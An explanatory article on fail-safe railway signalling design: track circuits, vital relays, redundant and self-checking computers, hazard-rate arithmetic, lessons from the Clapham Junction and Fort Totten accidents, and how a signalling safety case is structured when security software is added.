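# Fail-safe design in railway signalling, and how added security functions are shown not to weaken the safety case

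## How signalling keeps trains apart, and what fail-safe means

Railway signalling is the equipment and rules that keep trains from hitting one another or running over points (the movable rails at a junction) that are set the wrong way. According to the university textbook *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021), signalling locks the movable parts of the track in position, checks that the track is clear, locks out conflicting movements, and keeps trains a safe distance apart.

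For more than a century, engineers did these jobs with levers, wires and electrical relays. Computers now do much of the work, and because they exchange messages over data networks, they can be attacked. Railways have therefore begun to add security software for encryption, traffic filtering and attack detection. They are adding it to systems that engineers designed, and safety authorities approved, on the principle that a failure should leave trains standing still.

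### Why a train needs permission to move

A train cannot steer round an obstacle, and it takes a long way to stop, even from a modest speed. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the UK's accident investigator, describes an example in *Near miss between a passenger train and cars at Norwich Road* (2020). In November 2019, a passenger train in Norfolk, England, was travelling at about 45 mph when its crew saw the barriers of a level crossing rising about 150 metres ahead. The driver applied the emergency brake, and the train stopped about 230 metres beyond the crossing, nearly 400 metres from where the crew had seen the barriers rising.

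Pachl explains that on all but slow lines, the stopping distance is generally greater than the distance a driver can see, so a driver who brakes only when the train ahead comes into view will generally brake too late. Railways therefore divide the line into block sections and normally admit only one train at a time to each. To enter a section, a train needs a movement authority, which is permission to run only as far as a stated point. On most lines, a trackside signal gives this authority, which extends to the next main signal. On newer lines, a computer sends the authority by radio to a screen in the cab.

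A driver who had no warning before reaching a red signal could not stop in time, so an earlier signal must give a warning at least the braking distance before the red one. *Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the US signalling rules, requires railroads to space signals so that drivers can obey each one with ordinary rather than emergency braking.

Plain track between stations needs little more than this. A junction also needs an interlocking, because two trains in different sections can be heading for the same piece of rail, and a set of points could move under a train. The interlocking is the equipment that allows a signal to clear only when the route is set, locked and free of conflicting movements. For example, when a signaller requests a route from a platform to the main line, the interlocking moves each set of points to the right position and locks it. It then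 locks out every other route that would cross or join this one, checks that the track is clear, and only then lets the signal show proceed. Pachl notes that signals of this kind normally stand at stop.

### The safe state

In the November 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for electronic signalling equipment, a safe state is a condition that continues to preserve safety, and fail-safe equipment can enter or remain in a safe state when something fails. The definitions do not specify which condition that is. On a railway, it can be a stopped train, because a stationary train does not run into anything and the signals behind it keep other trains out of its section. Some industries have no good equivalent, since an aircraft in flight, for example, cannot simply stop.

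The safe state is stop for a signal, standing with the brakes on for a train, and barriers down for a road crossing. Long stoppages carry their own risks, because staff then have to move trains on spoken or written authority, but for most failures stopping is safer.

Signal engineers call a failure right-side if it leaves the equipment in its safe state, and wrong-side if it leaves the equipment in a dangerous one, such as a signal showing proceed when it should show stop. Fail-safe equipment need not be reliable. A signal that fails every week is still fail-safe if it always shows red when it fails.

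### The closed track circuit, step by step

The standard illustration of fail-safe design is the track circuit, which detects trains. In 1870 the American engineer William Robinson built an automatic signal on an open circuit. When the section was empty, no current reached the signal and it showed clear. A broken wire also cut off the current, so the signal could show clear even with a train in the section. In 1872 Robinson reversed the arrangement, so that the signal needed current to show clear.

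In the second design, which railways still use, insulated joints separate the rails of one section from those of the next. A battery or other low-voltage source feeds the two rails at one end of the section. At the other end, the rails connect to a relay, an electromagnet that holds contacts closed while current flows through its coil. The current runs out along one rail, through the coil and back along the other. The contacts are part of the circuit that lets the signal show proceed, so the signal can show proceed only while current flows around the whole loop.

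When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails through a far lower resistance than the relay coil, so nearly all the current flows through them instead. Engineers call this shunting the circuit. The coil loses its current, the contacts fall open and the signal goes to stop. When the last axle leaves the section, current returns to the coil and the contacts close again.

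If a rail snaps, a wire is cut, or the battery dies, current stops reaching the relay and its contacts fall open. The circuit cannot distinguish these faults from a train, but it doesn't need to, because the signal goes to stop in every case. A technician then goes out to find the cause.

The US Code of Federal Regulations calls this idea the closed circuit principle. Its definition, *Principle, closed circuit*, describes a normally energised circuit whose interruption sends the controlled function to its most restrictive condition. Part 236 requires the principle for nearly all control circuits that affect train safety. A companion rule, *Signal control circuits; requirements* (1996), extends it to the signal, which must show its most restrictive indication whenever the relay drops or the signal's own control circuit loses power. Even a burnt-out lamp must not produce a less restrictive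 indication than the railroad intended.

### What the circuit does not catch

All of these faults cut off current to the relay. The design does not protect against a fault that wrongly keeps current flowing to the relay or starts it flowing.

Rust, sand or crushed leaves on the rail can stop a track circuit from detecting a train. The wheels no longer make good enough electrical contact to short-circuit the rails, so current keeps reaching the relay and the section appears empty. US railroads must maintain each circuit so that the relay drops when a test resistance of 0.06 ohm joins the dry rails, but this test does not show that the circuit will detect a train that makes poorer contact. Part 236 excuses a failure to detect a train when sand, rust, dirt or grease is the cause, but a railroad that knows of such conditions must protect its trains by other means. For rust, this is usually a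 rule that a train must pass over the section at least once in a set period, typically a day. If none has, Pachl writes, the next train must proceed on sight unless staff can check by other means that the section is clear.

The number of axles also affects whether track circuits detect a train. The US passenger operator Amtrak has had to run at least seven of its Superliner coaches on trains between Chicago and Carbondale because shorter trains did not reliably trigger the circuits, the magazine *Trains* reported. *Safety Bulletin 2025-05* (2025), from the US regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), describes a collision in Illinois between a pick-up truck and a locomotive running alone on six axles. The crossing's lights and gates had not activated, and one person in the truck died. The FRA's preliminary finding was that the crew had not followed the special rules for equipment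 with too few axles. Protection in such cases depends heavily on people remembering a procedure.

The near miss in Norfolk had a similar cause. Norwich Road crossing used a predictor, a special track circuit that estimates a train's distance from the length of rail between the train and the crossing. Leaf-fall and damp weather had contaminated the rails, and the railway ran no cleaning trains on that line at weekends. Newly introduced trains were also running on only a narrow band of the rail, which made poor contact more likely. The predictor overestimated the train's distance, and the barriers rose. Two cars crossed, and the train missed the second car by less than half a second.

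On the previous day the barriers had failed to rise after a train passed on the other track, and a maintenance team attributed that to the rail surface as well. The same kind of dirt had caused a right-side failure on the Saturday and a wrong-side failure on the Sunday. RAIB reports that a team tested the crossing on the Sunday evening and found it working as designed.

The second possibility, a fault that supplies current of its own, caused a collision that killed nine people in Washington, D.C., in June 2009. A metro train had stopped near Fort Totten station. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) that the electronics of the track circuit beneath the train had gone into parasitic oscillation, an unwanted electrical vibration. This created a spurious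 signal that passed for the one that should have arrived through the rails. The control system therefore stopped detecting the stationary train and sent the train behind it a speed command of 55 mph.

The NTSB also tested circuit modules from near another station, Rosslyn, where trains had twice come close to colliding in 2005. The modules had the same oscillation, and archived data traced the problem back to 1988, the earliest year on record. A right-side failure gets noticed because trains stop and passengers complain, but this wrong-side failure went on for at least 17 years before the near-collisions. The operator had developed a better test after 2005, but none of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew of it.

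### Putting numbers on dangerous failures

Since no design catches everything, engineers also have to say how often a dangerous failure may happen. They first divide faults into random and systematic ones. Random faults have physical causes, such as a resistor burning out or a soldered joint cracking. Nobody can predict when one will occur, but engineers can estimate a rate from records of many identical parts. Systematic faults are mistakes in specification, design or software. Every copy of the product contains the mistake from the first day, and it takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

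*Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019), a paper by a retired engineer, argues that design errors and random faults are less distinct than they look, because to an operator who does not know about a design error, its effects are as unpredictable as those of a burnt-out component. On this view, the real difference is in the defences against them. A second computer protects against a random fault in the first, but does not help if both run the same faulty program.

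A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident, such as a signal at proceed with a train standing in the section beyond. Each hazard has a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency, per hour of operation, at which it may occur. The supplier divides that rate among the functions that could cause the hazard, as the CENELEC report *Railway applications* describes, and uses a table to convert each share into a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4. If a railway tolerates a hazard at 10⁻⁸ per hour and either of two functions could cause it alone, each might receive 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which falls in SIL 4, the strictest grade.

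| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, for one item in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

A function with a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or more gets no SIL, only what CENELEC calls basic integrity. The figures in the last column come from dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year, so one failure in 10⁸ hours is one in about 11,400 years. But a railway owns many items, and if 10,000 of them each fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, it should expect roughly one such failure a year.

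Figures like these can be checked only partly. Suppliers calculate the rate from random failures alone. The standards address systematic faults by prescribing development and checking methods, which are stricter at higher SILs. According to Short, the belief that SIL 4 methods hold design errors to a SIL 4 rate began as expert opinion. Short tried to test it against service records and found that SIL 4 equipment had run for about 710 million hours without an accident from an unsafe failure. Cautiously assuming one accident gives a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

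But most dangerous failures do not end in an accident. Short used a ratio from British trains that had passed red signals, about 500 potentially dangerous incidents to each accident, to estimate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is the SIL 2 band. Adding estimates for the many units whose numbers had not been published lowered the figure to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of SIL 4. The result is a cautious upper estimate based on a borrowed ratio, so it neither confirms the SIL 4 claim nor is strong evidence against it. Better data are scarce. European railways recorded just under 500 wrong-side signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, but the published figures do not separate computers from older equipment.

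Security software fits badly into this scheme because its typical faults are mistakes in code and configuration, which no calculated failure rate covers. Some of its failures will be harmless in the way a cut wire is. If a filter blocks a genuine message, for example, the trackside computer receives nothing and the signal goes to stop. Others could resemble the leaves at Norwich Road or the oscillation at Fort Totten, for instance if the software let an out-of-date proceed command through, or delayed the computer that should have been putting a signal to stop. CENELEC's draft lists the relationship between cybersecurity and safety among its new topics but leaves the cybersecurity requirements to other standards. What must a railway show before it adds security software, so that an assessor can accept that the software will neither cause a wrong-side failure nor hide one?

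## Three ways to make signalling equipment fail safely

Every fail-safe design depends on an assumption, and added security software becomes dangerous if it makes that assumption false. The track circuit depends on a relay that opens when its current stops. A computer does not default to a safe state in this way, because a faulty memory cell can hold the value for "proceed" as easily as the value for "stop". *Railway applications*, CENELEC's withdrawn guide to EN 50129, therefore distinguishes inherent, composite and reactive fail-safe devices, and describes the threats to each.

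An inherently fail-safe device can fail only in harmless ways. A composite device has two or more channels, which are separate circuits or computers doing the same job, and lets a train move only if enough of them agree. In a reactive device, one channel does the job while a separate check looks for faults and forces the safe state when it finds one. CENELEC approved the final text of the new EN 50129 in April 2026. The British edition, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), covers fault management in an annex that anyone claiming to follow the standard must also follow.

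### Inherent fail-safety: the vital relay

An ordinary relay can stick if its return spring breaks, if too much current welds its contacts together, or if leftover magnetism holds its moving part in place after the current stops. A vital relay, the type that signal engineers use in safety circuits, guards against each of these faults. In the classic design, gravity pulls the moving part down, so there is no spring to break. One contact of each pair contains carbon, which does not weld to metal. A small non-magnetic stop keeps the moving part from touching the magnet, so the leftover magnetism is too weak to hold it.

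The assumption is that engineers have thought of every credible way the device can fail, and that physics makes each one harmless. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), on particle accelerator controls, gives the example of a lift, where a ratchet stops the car from dropping if the cable breaks. It also uses the industrial name for the closed circuit principle, "de-energize-to-trip".

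But a device is fail-safe only against particular dangers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, argues that "fail-safe" describes a protection function against a specified sequence of events, rather than a component in itself. A vital relay protects against loss of current, but not against a false feed, in which current reaches the signal by a path that bypasses the relay's contacts.

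The usual defence against a stray connection is double switching, also called double cutting. The relay has contacts in both the wire that feeds current to the next device and the wire that carries it back. A single stray connection on the feed side then does no harm, because the return side is still open.

A landslip detector shows the benefit of double switching. The detector is a wire buried in an embankment that breaks if the earth moves, but wet earth might join the broken ends and keep the current flowing. If the landslip cuts both the feed and the return, the wet earth will probably blow a fuse or short-circuit the relay, and either one gives the warning. Double switching needs more wire, more contacts and sometimes more relays, so railways have used it selectively.

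### The loose wire at Clapham Junction

On 12 December 1988 a single false feed led to 35 deaths near Clapham Junction in south-west London. The public inquiry report, Hidden (1989), *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident*, describes the circuit in detail. The relays were a little larger and heavier than a car battery, with glass sides so that staff could see whether the contacts had dropped. Their design dated from the early 1900s and had an excellent record.

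Signal WF138 stood just under a mile from the room that housed its relays, on a busy line into London. Two track circuits, DL and DM, covered the track beyond it. Each had a relay in that room, and the signal could show proceed only if current passed through contacts on both relays. A train on either track circuit would open a contact and turn the signal red.

In the old wiring, a wire ran straight from the DM relay to a fuse. On Sunday 27 November, a technician had to replace it with the new design's path, which also went through the DL relay. The technician connected the new wires correctly but left the old one attached at the fuse. At the relay end, the technician disconnected the old wire and pushed it aside without cutting it back or tying it away. Hidden concluded that its bare end had no insulating tape either.

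Two weeks later, on 11 December, the same technician replaced the relay next to DM. The work disturbed the wires, and the bare end sprang back against its old terminal. Current could now flow from the DM relay to the fuse without passing through the DL contacts. A train standing on DL would still short-circuit the rails and make the DL relay drop, but the signal would keep showing proceed.

The first trains the next morning ran far enough apart that this did no harm. The DM contacts still worked, so the signal did turn red, but only once a train had moved from DL to DM. Some drivers noticed signals changing in an odd order and assumed that the signaller had a reason, which Hidden accepted as a fair conclusion. Traffic grew from five trains in the half-hour after 06:10 to twelve in the half-hour before 08:10.

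Then a driver saw WF138 turn red and stopped at the next signal to telephone the signaller, confident that WF138 was now protecting the train from behind. WF138 was not protecting it, and the following train passed the signal, came round a curve and hit the stationary train, then struck an empty one on the next track. Nearly 500 people were injured.

The signal's circuit had relay contacts only on the feed side. With double switching, the loose wire alone could not have kept the signal at proceed.

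The inquiry found that the relays had played no part in the accident and that several people had missed the chance to catch the mistake. The supervisor spent 27 November working outside with a track gang and never entered the relay room. Written instructions required an independent wire count, in which someone other than the installer compares the number of wires on each terminal with the diagram. Neither the supervisor nor the testing engineer did one, and the technician said that in their experience nobody ever did. Hidden concluded that a proper count would have prevented the accident. Testing how the signal behaved might well have found nothing wrong that evening, because the old wire was not yet touching its terminal.

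British railways changed their rules for design, installation and testing after the Clapham inquiry, but similar mistakes have recurred. RAIB's *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023) identifies six incidents in which people misapplied those rules. After a collision at Waterloo in 2017, RAIB expressed concern in *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) that the industry was forgetting the lessons of Clapham. In RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield, Derbyshire* (2023), the chief inspector compared that October 2022 incident with Clapham, Waterloo and a derailment at Dalwhinnie in 2021. In each case, someone had introduced a wiring fault that testing missed.

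In all of these cases, an alteration made a working system dangerous. Adding a security function is also an alteration, and a vital relay cannot show that someone has bypassed it.

### Composite fail-safety: channels that must agree

A modern processor can contain billions of transistors, and nobody can show that every possible fault in them is harmless. Composite designs accept that one channel may fail dangerously, but assume that the others will not fail in the same way before the first fault is detected.

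In a two-out-of-two design, two channels receive the same inputs and each calculate a command, and a comparator allows a proceed command through only if the two match. If one channel wrongly calculates proceed, the comparator detects the mismatch and the signal goes to stop. This makes the equipment less reliable, since a fault in either channel can stop the trains, and two channels have about twice as many faults as one.

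A two-out-of-three design adds a third channel and takes a majority vote. If one channel's output differs from the other two, the system disconnects that channel and continues with the others, so trains keep running while a technician replaces it.

The best-known example is Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail developed with two manufacturers. Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (2025) dates its first use on a conventionally signalled line to September 1985, at Leamington Spa. About 600 SSIs are still in service. Engineers calculated that the equipment would fail on average once every 2.5 years, but in practice it has failed about once every ten years.

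As Morley (1996) explains in *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design*, SSI runs identical software on three identical processors, and each processor votes on the outputs of all three. When a majority votes against a processor, the system disconnects it, and the remaining two keep working as long as they agree. A replacement must copy the current state of the railway from those two before it can join them.

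SSI's object controllers, the trackside computers that drive the signals and points, each have duplicate control paths. If these diverge, or the controller detects a fault, it sets its outputs to the most restrictive state, such as a red signal. SSI has a third processor in the central interlocking because a failure there could stop a whole station, while a failure at one signal delays trains only at that signal.

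### How often both channels fail

The value of a second channel depends on how long the first fault lasts. In CENELEC's draft definitions, the fault detection time runs from a failure to the detection of the resulting fault. Negation means enforcing a safe state after detecting a hazardous fault, and the negation time runs from detection to the safe state. The two intervals add up to the time, t, during which a second failure would be dangerous.

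Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously λ times per hour, and the failures are independent. Either channel can fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 2λ. The other channel then has t hours in which to fail, and the chance that it does is about λt, as long as that number is small. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which both are faulty together:

hazard rate ≈ 2λ × λt = 2λ²t

If λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour, each channel fails dangerously about once in 11 years. With t at one hour, the result is 2 × (10⁻⁵)² × 1, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is about once in 570,000 years. With t at ten hours, it is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A two-out-of-three system has three pairs of channels that could fail together, so its rate is three times as high. The third channel keeps trains running but makes the system slightly less safe.

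This formula is why designers put so much work into finding faults early. A comparator detects a fault only when it changes an output, so a damaged memory cell that matters only for one rarely used route could go undetected for months. In that time, the second channel could also develop a fault. Background self-tests shorten the time a fault stays undetected.

*A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation of N-modular redundant computer systems* (Flammini, Marrone and colleagues, 2013) gives a more detailed version for railway control computers. Flammini and Marrone worked for the signalling company Ansaldo STS. In their model, the probability that a computer has a fault in any given hour is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Diagnostic checks catch most of these faults, leaving a probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ that a computer produces a wrong output.

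The probability that both computers give a wrong answer in the same hour is about 4.8 × 10⁻¹². The comparison catches the error unless the two wrong answers match, which has a one-in-ten chance in the model. The probability of a dangerous output per hour is therefore 4.8 × 10⁻¹³ for a two-out-of-two system and about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² for a two-out-of-three system. The second figure is equivalent to one dangerous output in roughly 79 million years. It is about 700 times lower than the requirement Flammini and colleagues use for comparison, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour for the trackside half of the European train control system.

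### What happens when the channels share a weakness

Both calculations assume that the channels fail independently. But some failures may strike both channels at once, perhaps because of a power surge or a shared software mistake. If these make up 1% of dangerous failures and λ is 10⁻⁵, they add 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. No comparator can catch them, because the channels agree.

| How long a fault lasts (t) | Independent failures only, per hour | With 1% of failures shared, per hour |
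|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 year | about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

When t is one hour, the shared failures make the hazard rate 500 times higher, and the system drops from better than SIL 4 to the edge of SIL 2. Finding faults faster barely helps. Cutting t from ten hours to one second improves the middle column by a factor of 36,000 but leaves the right-hand column almost unchanged. t matters again only when faults last for months.

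To keep shared failures below 10⁻⁹ per hour, no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000 could affect both channels. Nobody could establish that by watching equipment in service, because a channel fails dangerously only about once in 11 years. Observing 10,000 such failures would take about 114,000 years with one channel, or more than a century with 1,000. The claim that the channels are independent therefore has to rest mostly on an argument about the design.

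Flammini and colleagues explicitly leave shared failures out of their model, citing electrical isolation and optical-fibre links as ways to keep the computers separate. They also leave out software errors, because the CENELEC standard treats these as systematic. That is a fair reading of the standard, but with both exclusions the 79 million years covers only hardware faults in computers that share no weakness. If one in 1,000 of the wrong outputs in their model came from a shared cause, it would add about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is 1,500 times the calculated rate for two-out-of-three and more than double the rate the requirement allows.

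They also exclude the case where both computers receive the same wrong input, reasoning that other mechanisms, such as redundancy codes, protect the inputs. Redundancy codes can detect that a message changed in transit, but not that the sensor's reading was wrong. At Fort Totten, a faulty track circuit reported an occupied section as clear, and even three faultless processors comparing results would have agreed that it was clear.

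SSI's identical software is another shared weakness. To address this, British Rail kept the safety-critical program small, at about 20,000 bytes, and analysed it thoroughly. Morley describes checks of its functions, structure, information flow and timing, followed by extensive testing.

The program also needs data for each location, describing which routes conflict and what conditions each signal requires. Engineers prepared these data by hand and checked them by inspection and testing. Morley notes that a railway layout allows far too many combinations to simulate them all. A condition missing from the data would be missing from all three processors.

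Using a mathematical model, Morley also found "moderately serious design flaws" in the rules that neighbouring SSIs use to set a route across the boundary between them, along with a simple correction that barely reduced performance. All three processors in an SSI would have followed the same flawed rules, so they would still have agreed with each other.

A common defence against shared mistakes is diversity, which CENELEC's draft defines as having two or more different ways of achieving an objective. Two channels might use different processors, or programs written by different teams. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* claims only that diversity can reduce susceptibility to shared causes. Diversity does not remove them, because two teams given the same mistaken specification will probably both write the mistake into their programs, and an attacker who can alter both channels can alter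 them consistently.

### Reactive fail-safety: finding the fault in time

A single channel costs less than two, but its output takes effect without a second channel to confirm it. Reactive designs assume that a separate check will detect any dangerous fault and that the equipment will reach a safe state before the fault does harm.

The simplest check is a watchdog, a timer that the program must reset at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and cuts power to the outputs. A watchdog does not detect a program that keeps resetting the timer while calculating wrong answers. Self-tests go further by having the processor do calculations with known answers and write patterns to its memory to check that they come back unchanged. These tests find lasting damage, but a brief disturbance can corrupt one calculation and leave the hardware working normally for the next test. In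 the model by Flammini and colleagues, such passing faults caused 68% of the dangerous outputs.

Coded processing checks the calculations themselves. French engineers developed a form of it in the 1980s for trains on line A of the Paris RER, the city's regional express network. The program multiplies every number it stores by a large constant and adds a signature specific to that variable.

With a constant of 97, which is far too small for real use, the number 5 with a signature of 11 becomes 5 × 97 + 11, or 496. The number 7 with a signature of 23 becomes 702. Adding them gives 1,198, and dividing that by 97 gives 12, the correct sum, with a remainder of 34, the sum of the two signatures. Engineers can work out the expected remainder before the program runs.

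If a fault flips one digit of the binary result, the remainder changes. If the processor fetches the wrong variable, with a signature of 40 instead of 23, the remainder is 51. A real system also adds a value that changes with every cycle, so a correct result from an earlier cycle fails the check. A random error has roughly a one-in-97 chance of producing the expected remainder in this example, but only about one in 4 billion with a constant of about 4 billion.

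The code protects against a processor that does not follow its program, but not against errors in the program itself, because a processor that correctly calculates the wrong rule still produces the right signature. Developers therefore have to check the program by other means. Morley cites a Paris signalling system for which the manufacturer GEC Alsthom specified and verified 15,000 lines of code mathematically.

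The most important figure for any of these checks is the share of dangerous faults it misses. If a channel fails dangerously at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the checks find 99% of those faults, undetected dangerous faults occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is the same rate as for shared failures in two channels, and for a similar reason. Nothing reacts to the missed faults, however fast the check runs. The check must also be independent of the channel it monitors. If one failure can stop both the program and its watchdog, the watchdog gives no protection against that failure.

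In a reactive design, a wrong output can reach the signal and stay there until negation, whereas the comparator in a two-out-of-two design blocks it. Engineers therefore have to compare the detection and negation times with the speed at which the hazard develops. A train at 45 mph covers about 20 metres in a second. A one-second delay may be harmless at a signal with no train nearby but far too long for points that start to move just in front of a train.

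SSI relies on a time limit for messages between its central processors and its object controllers. The processors contact up to 63 controllers in turn, and a full round takes about 0.6 to 1 second. If the gaps between messages grow too long, the controllers treat this as a link fault and put their equipment into the safe state, whether the cable has broken or the processors have only slowed down.

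The check must also be able to act without relying on the faulty computer, and designers often use inherent fail-safety for this. A checking circuit can hold a vital relay closed while the checks succeed, with the power for the signal's proceed lamps running through the relay's contacts. If the computer, the checker or the power supply stops, the relay drops and the proceed lamps go out. Flammini and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for voting systems, in which an external fail-safe device shuts down the computer that disagrees with the others.

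The equipment must then stay in the safe state until it is safe to leave it. A computer that restarts may have lost its record of which routes were locked and where the trains were. When SSI first receives power, it orders all its trackside equipment into the safe state, refuses requests for routes, and waits for fresh reports from the track. A technician can then supervise its return to service. After a short power cut, SSI may still have some of its memory. If it has lost the record of routes, it stays disabled long enough for every train to stop, then restarts by itself.

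## What a signalling safety case contains

CENELEC's draft defines a safety case as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its safety requirements. The supplier uses it to convince the railway that buys the equipment and the authority that must approve its use. Neither of them knows what the supplier may know, for example that the two processors have separate power supplies and that the self-tests finish within an hour. The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), warns that safety cases can run to thousands of pages. Suppliers therefore also write a summary of the reasoning and evidence.

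CENELEC published the new edition of EN 50129 in May 2026. The British version, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), came out on 31 May, and the 2018 edition also stays in force until 31 May 2029. The foreword lists updated requirements for cybersecurity, the tools engineers use to build and check equipment, and safety qualification tests. The new edition also adds a column for basic integrity to its tables of development methods and moves much of the text on the technical safety report into a table.

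### The six parts

EN 50129 requires evidence of quality management, safety management, and functional and technical safety, each in its own report. In the safety case, a definition of the system comes before these reports, and a part on related safety cases and a conclusion come after them. The Irish regulator, the Commission for Railway Regulation (CRR), sets out its expectations under similar headings in its *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*.

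The system definition specifies which equipment the safety case covers. CRR asks for type identification, version numbers, modification status, positions on the network, and a description of every interface with the rest of the railway. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a test report applies to the installed product or to an earlier version.

The quality management report describes how people worked, because orderly work helps prevent systematic faults. CRR looks for supplier monitoring, control of changes, and proof that every unit in a production run is identical to the approved type. The report should reveal lapses like the missing wire counts at Clapham Junction.

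The safety management report covers how the project finds and controls hazards. It includes verification, which checks that each design step meets the requirements set by the previous step, and validation, which tests the finished product against its original requirements. CRR allows a project to refer to its safety plan instead of repeating it, but only for things the project has already achieved.

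The technical safety report explains why the design is safe and contains most of the engineering detail. The part on related safety cases lists the other cases this one depends on. The conclusion argues that the system is adequately safe, provided its users follow the stated application conditions.

### One hazard, from the log to a number

A signalling safety case includes a hazard log. For each hazard, such as a signal showing proceed when it should show stop, the log records the decisions made, the solutions chosen, and how far the project has got in implementing them.

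The entry needs a list of causes. Under CRR, engineers should look for hazards using structured checklists, records of past accidents, and workshops where experts imagine what could go wrong. The accident records would include the false feed at Clapham, and a checklist would probably include a faulty processor. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) gives a third cause from the Belgian railways, which have used SSI since 1992. The station's data may lack a condition for clearing a signal.

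The safety case then gives the tolerable hazard rate. If the interlocking and the object controller share a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour equally, each is allowed 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and must meet SIL 4.

If an object controller has two channels that each fail dangerously 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and self-tests find a fault within an hour, independent failures of both channels use up 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its hourly allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁹. That leaves 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ for failures that affect both channels at once, so no more than about one dangerous channel failure in 2,000 may be of that kind.

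The condition missing from the data has no failure rate, so the supplier can address it only with evidence about how engineers prepared and checked the data. The log entry should stay open until there is evidence addressing each cause, whether or not that cause has a failure rate.

### What the technical safety report has to show

**Correct operation** means that the equipment does what it should when nothing is broken. Fowler and Graebner (2023), in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems*, argue that safety assessment has tended to neglect it in favour of reliability. They start from the risk of trains moving with no protection at all. Signalling would reduce that risk most if it never failed, and failures make the reduction smaller. An assessor should therefore ask first whether the functions are sufficient when they work, and only then how often they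 fail.

Fowler and Graebner also dispute CENELEC's position that equipment meeting its railway standards need not separately show compliance with IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. They have found no evidence for this position in today's increasingly automated railways, though they invite readers to correct them. The 2026 edition of EN 50129 still contains a similar statement.

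Added equipment can disrupt correct operation even when it hasn't failed. A traffic filter between an interlocking and its object controllers delays every message slightly, and SSI's controllers treat a long gap between messages as a fault. The supplier has to show that messages still arrive in time with the filter in place.

The **Effects of faults** part contains the arguments for inherent, composite and reactive designs. The draft's annex on fault management has headings for single faults, the independence of items, the detection of single faults, the action that follows detection, multiple faults, and systematic faults. For the signal that wrongly clears, the supplier would show that the comparator blocks a proceed command from one faulty channel, that nothing the channels share can corrupt both, and that the controller stays in its safe state until someone can restart it safely. CRR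 also expects documented tests with simulated faults. If both channels' messages pass through one new filter, the supplier has to argue again that the channels are independent.

**External influences** are conditions around the equipment, such as heat, damp, vibration and electrical interference. CRR wants evidence that the equipment reacts acceptably at the limits of its specified range and degrades safely beyond them. A new device in the same cabinet gives off heat and electrical noise, so it can affect the signalling even if no cable connects them. NPSA's guidance also counts the security environment as an external influence, and the 2026 edition has a separate clause on the subject.

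**Safety-related application conditions** are rules for operating, maintaining and disposing of the equipment that its users must follow for the safety case to hold. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021), which describes checking interlocking data with a tool called SafeCap, gives examples. Staff must install trackside equipment as the signalling plans show, and must wire the interlocking's inputs and outputs to match the functions in its data. If the plans show two sets of points always moving together, staff must wire them to do so. SafeCap checks only the data, so it would not detect a signal connected to the wrong output.

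**Safety qualification tests** try the finished system in conditions close to real service, often with other protection in place until the results are known. CRR asks for the test procedures as well as the reports so that a reader can see what each test could have found, which turned out to matter a great deal on the Cambrian line.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A reader judging thousands of pages needs to see how they fit together. NPSA describes one way to show this, which is to separate claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "this signal will not clear wrongly". Evidence is a fact that someone can inspect, such as a test report or a calculation. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A claim with no justification is an assumption and should be recognisable as one.

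Broad claims have to be split until each piece is narrow enough for evidence to support or refute it. For the wrongly clearing signal, the top of the structure might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The interlocking asks for every condition the route needs | Each signalling rule leads to a line in the specification and from there to the data | Trace from rules to data, independent check of the data, route tests |
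| One faulty channel cannot clear the signal | The comparator blocks outputs that differ, and self-tests find the fault within an hour | Circuit analysis, simulated faults, failure-rate calculation |
| Almost no fault affects both channels | The channels have separate power, memory and wiring | Drawings, analysis of everything the channels share |
| The equipment works in this cabinet | Site conditions lie within the range the supplier tested | Climate and interference tests, site survey |
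| The installation matches the design | Someone other than the installer checked it | Wire count, commissioning tests |

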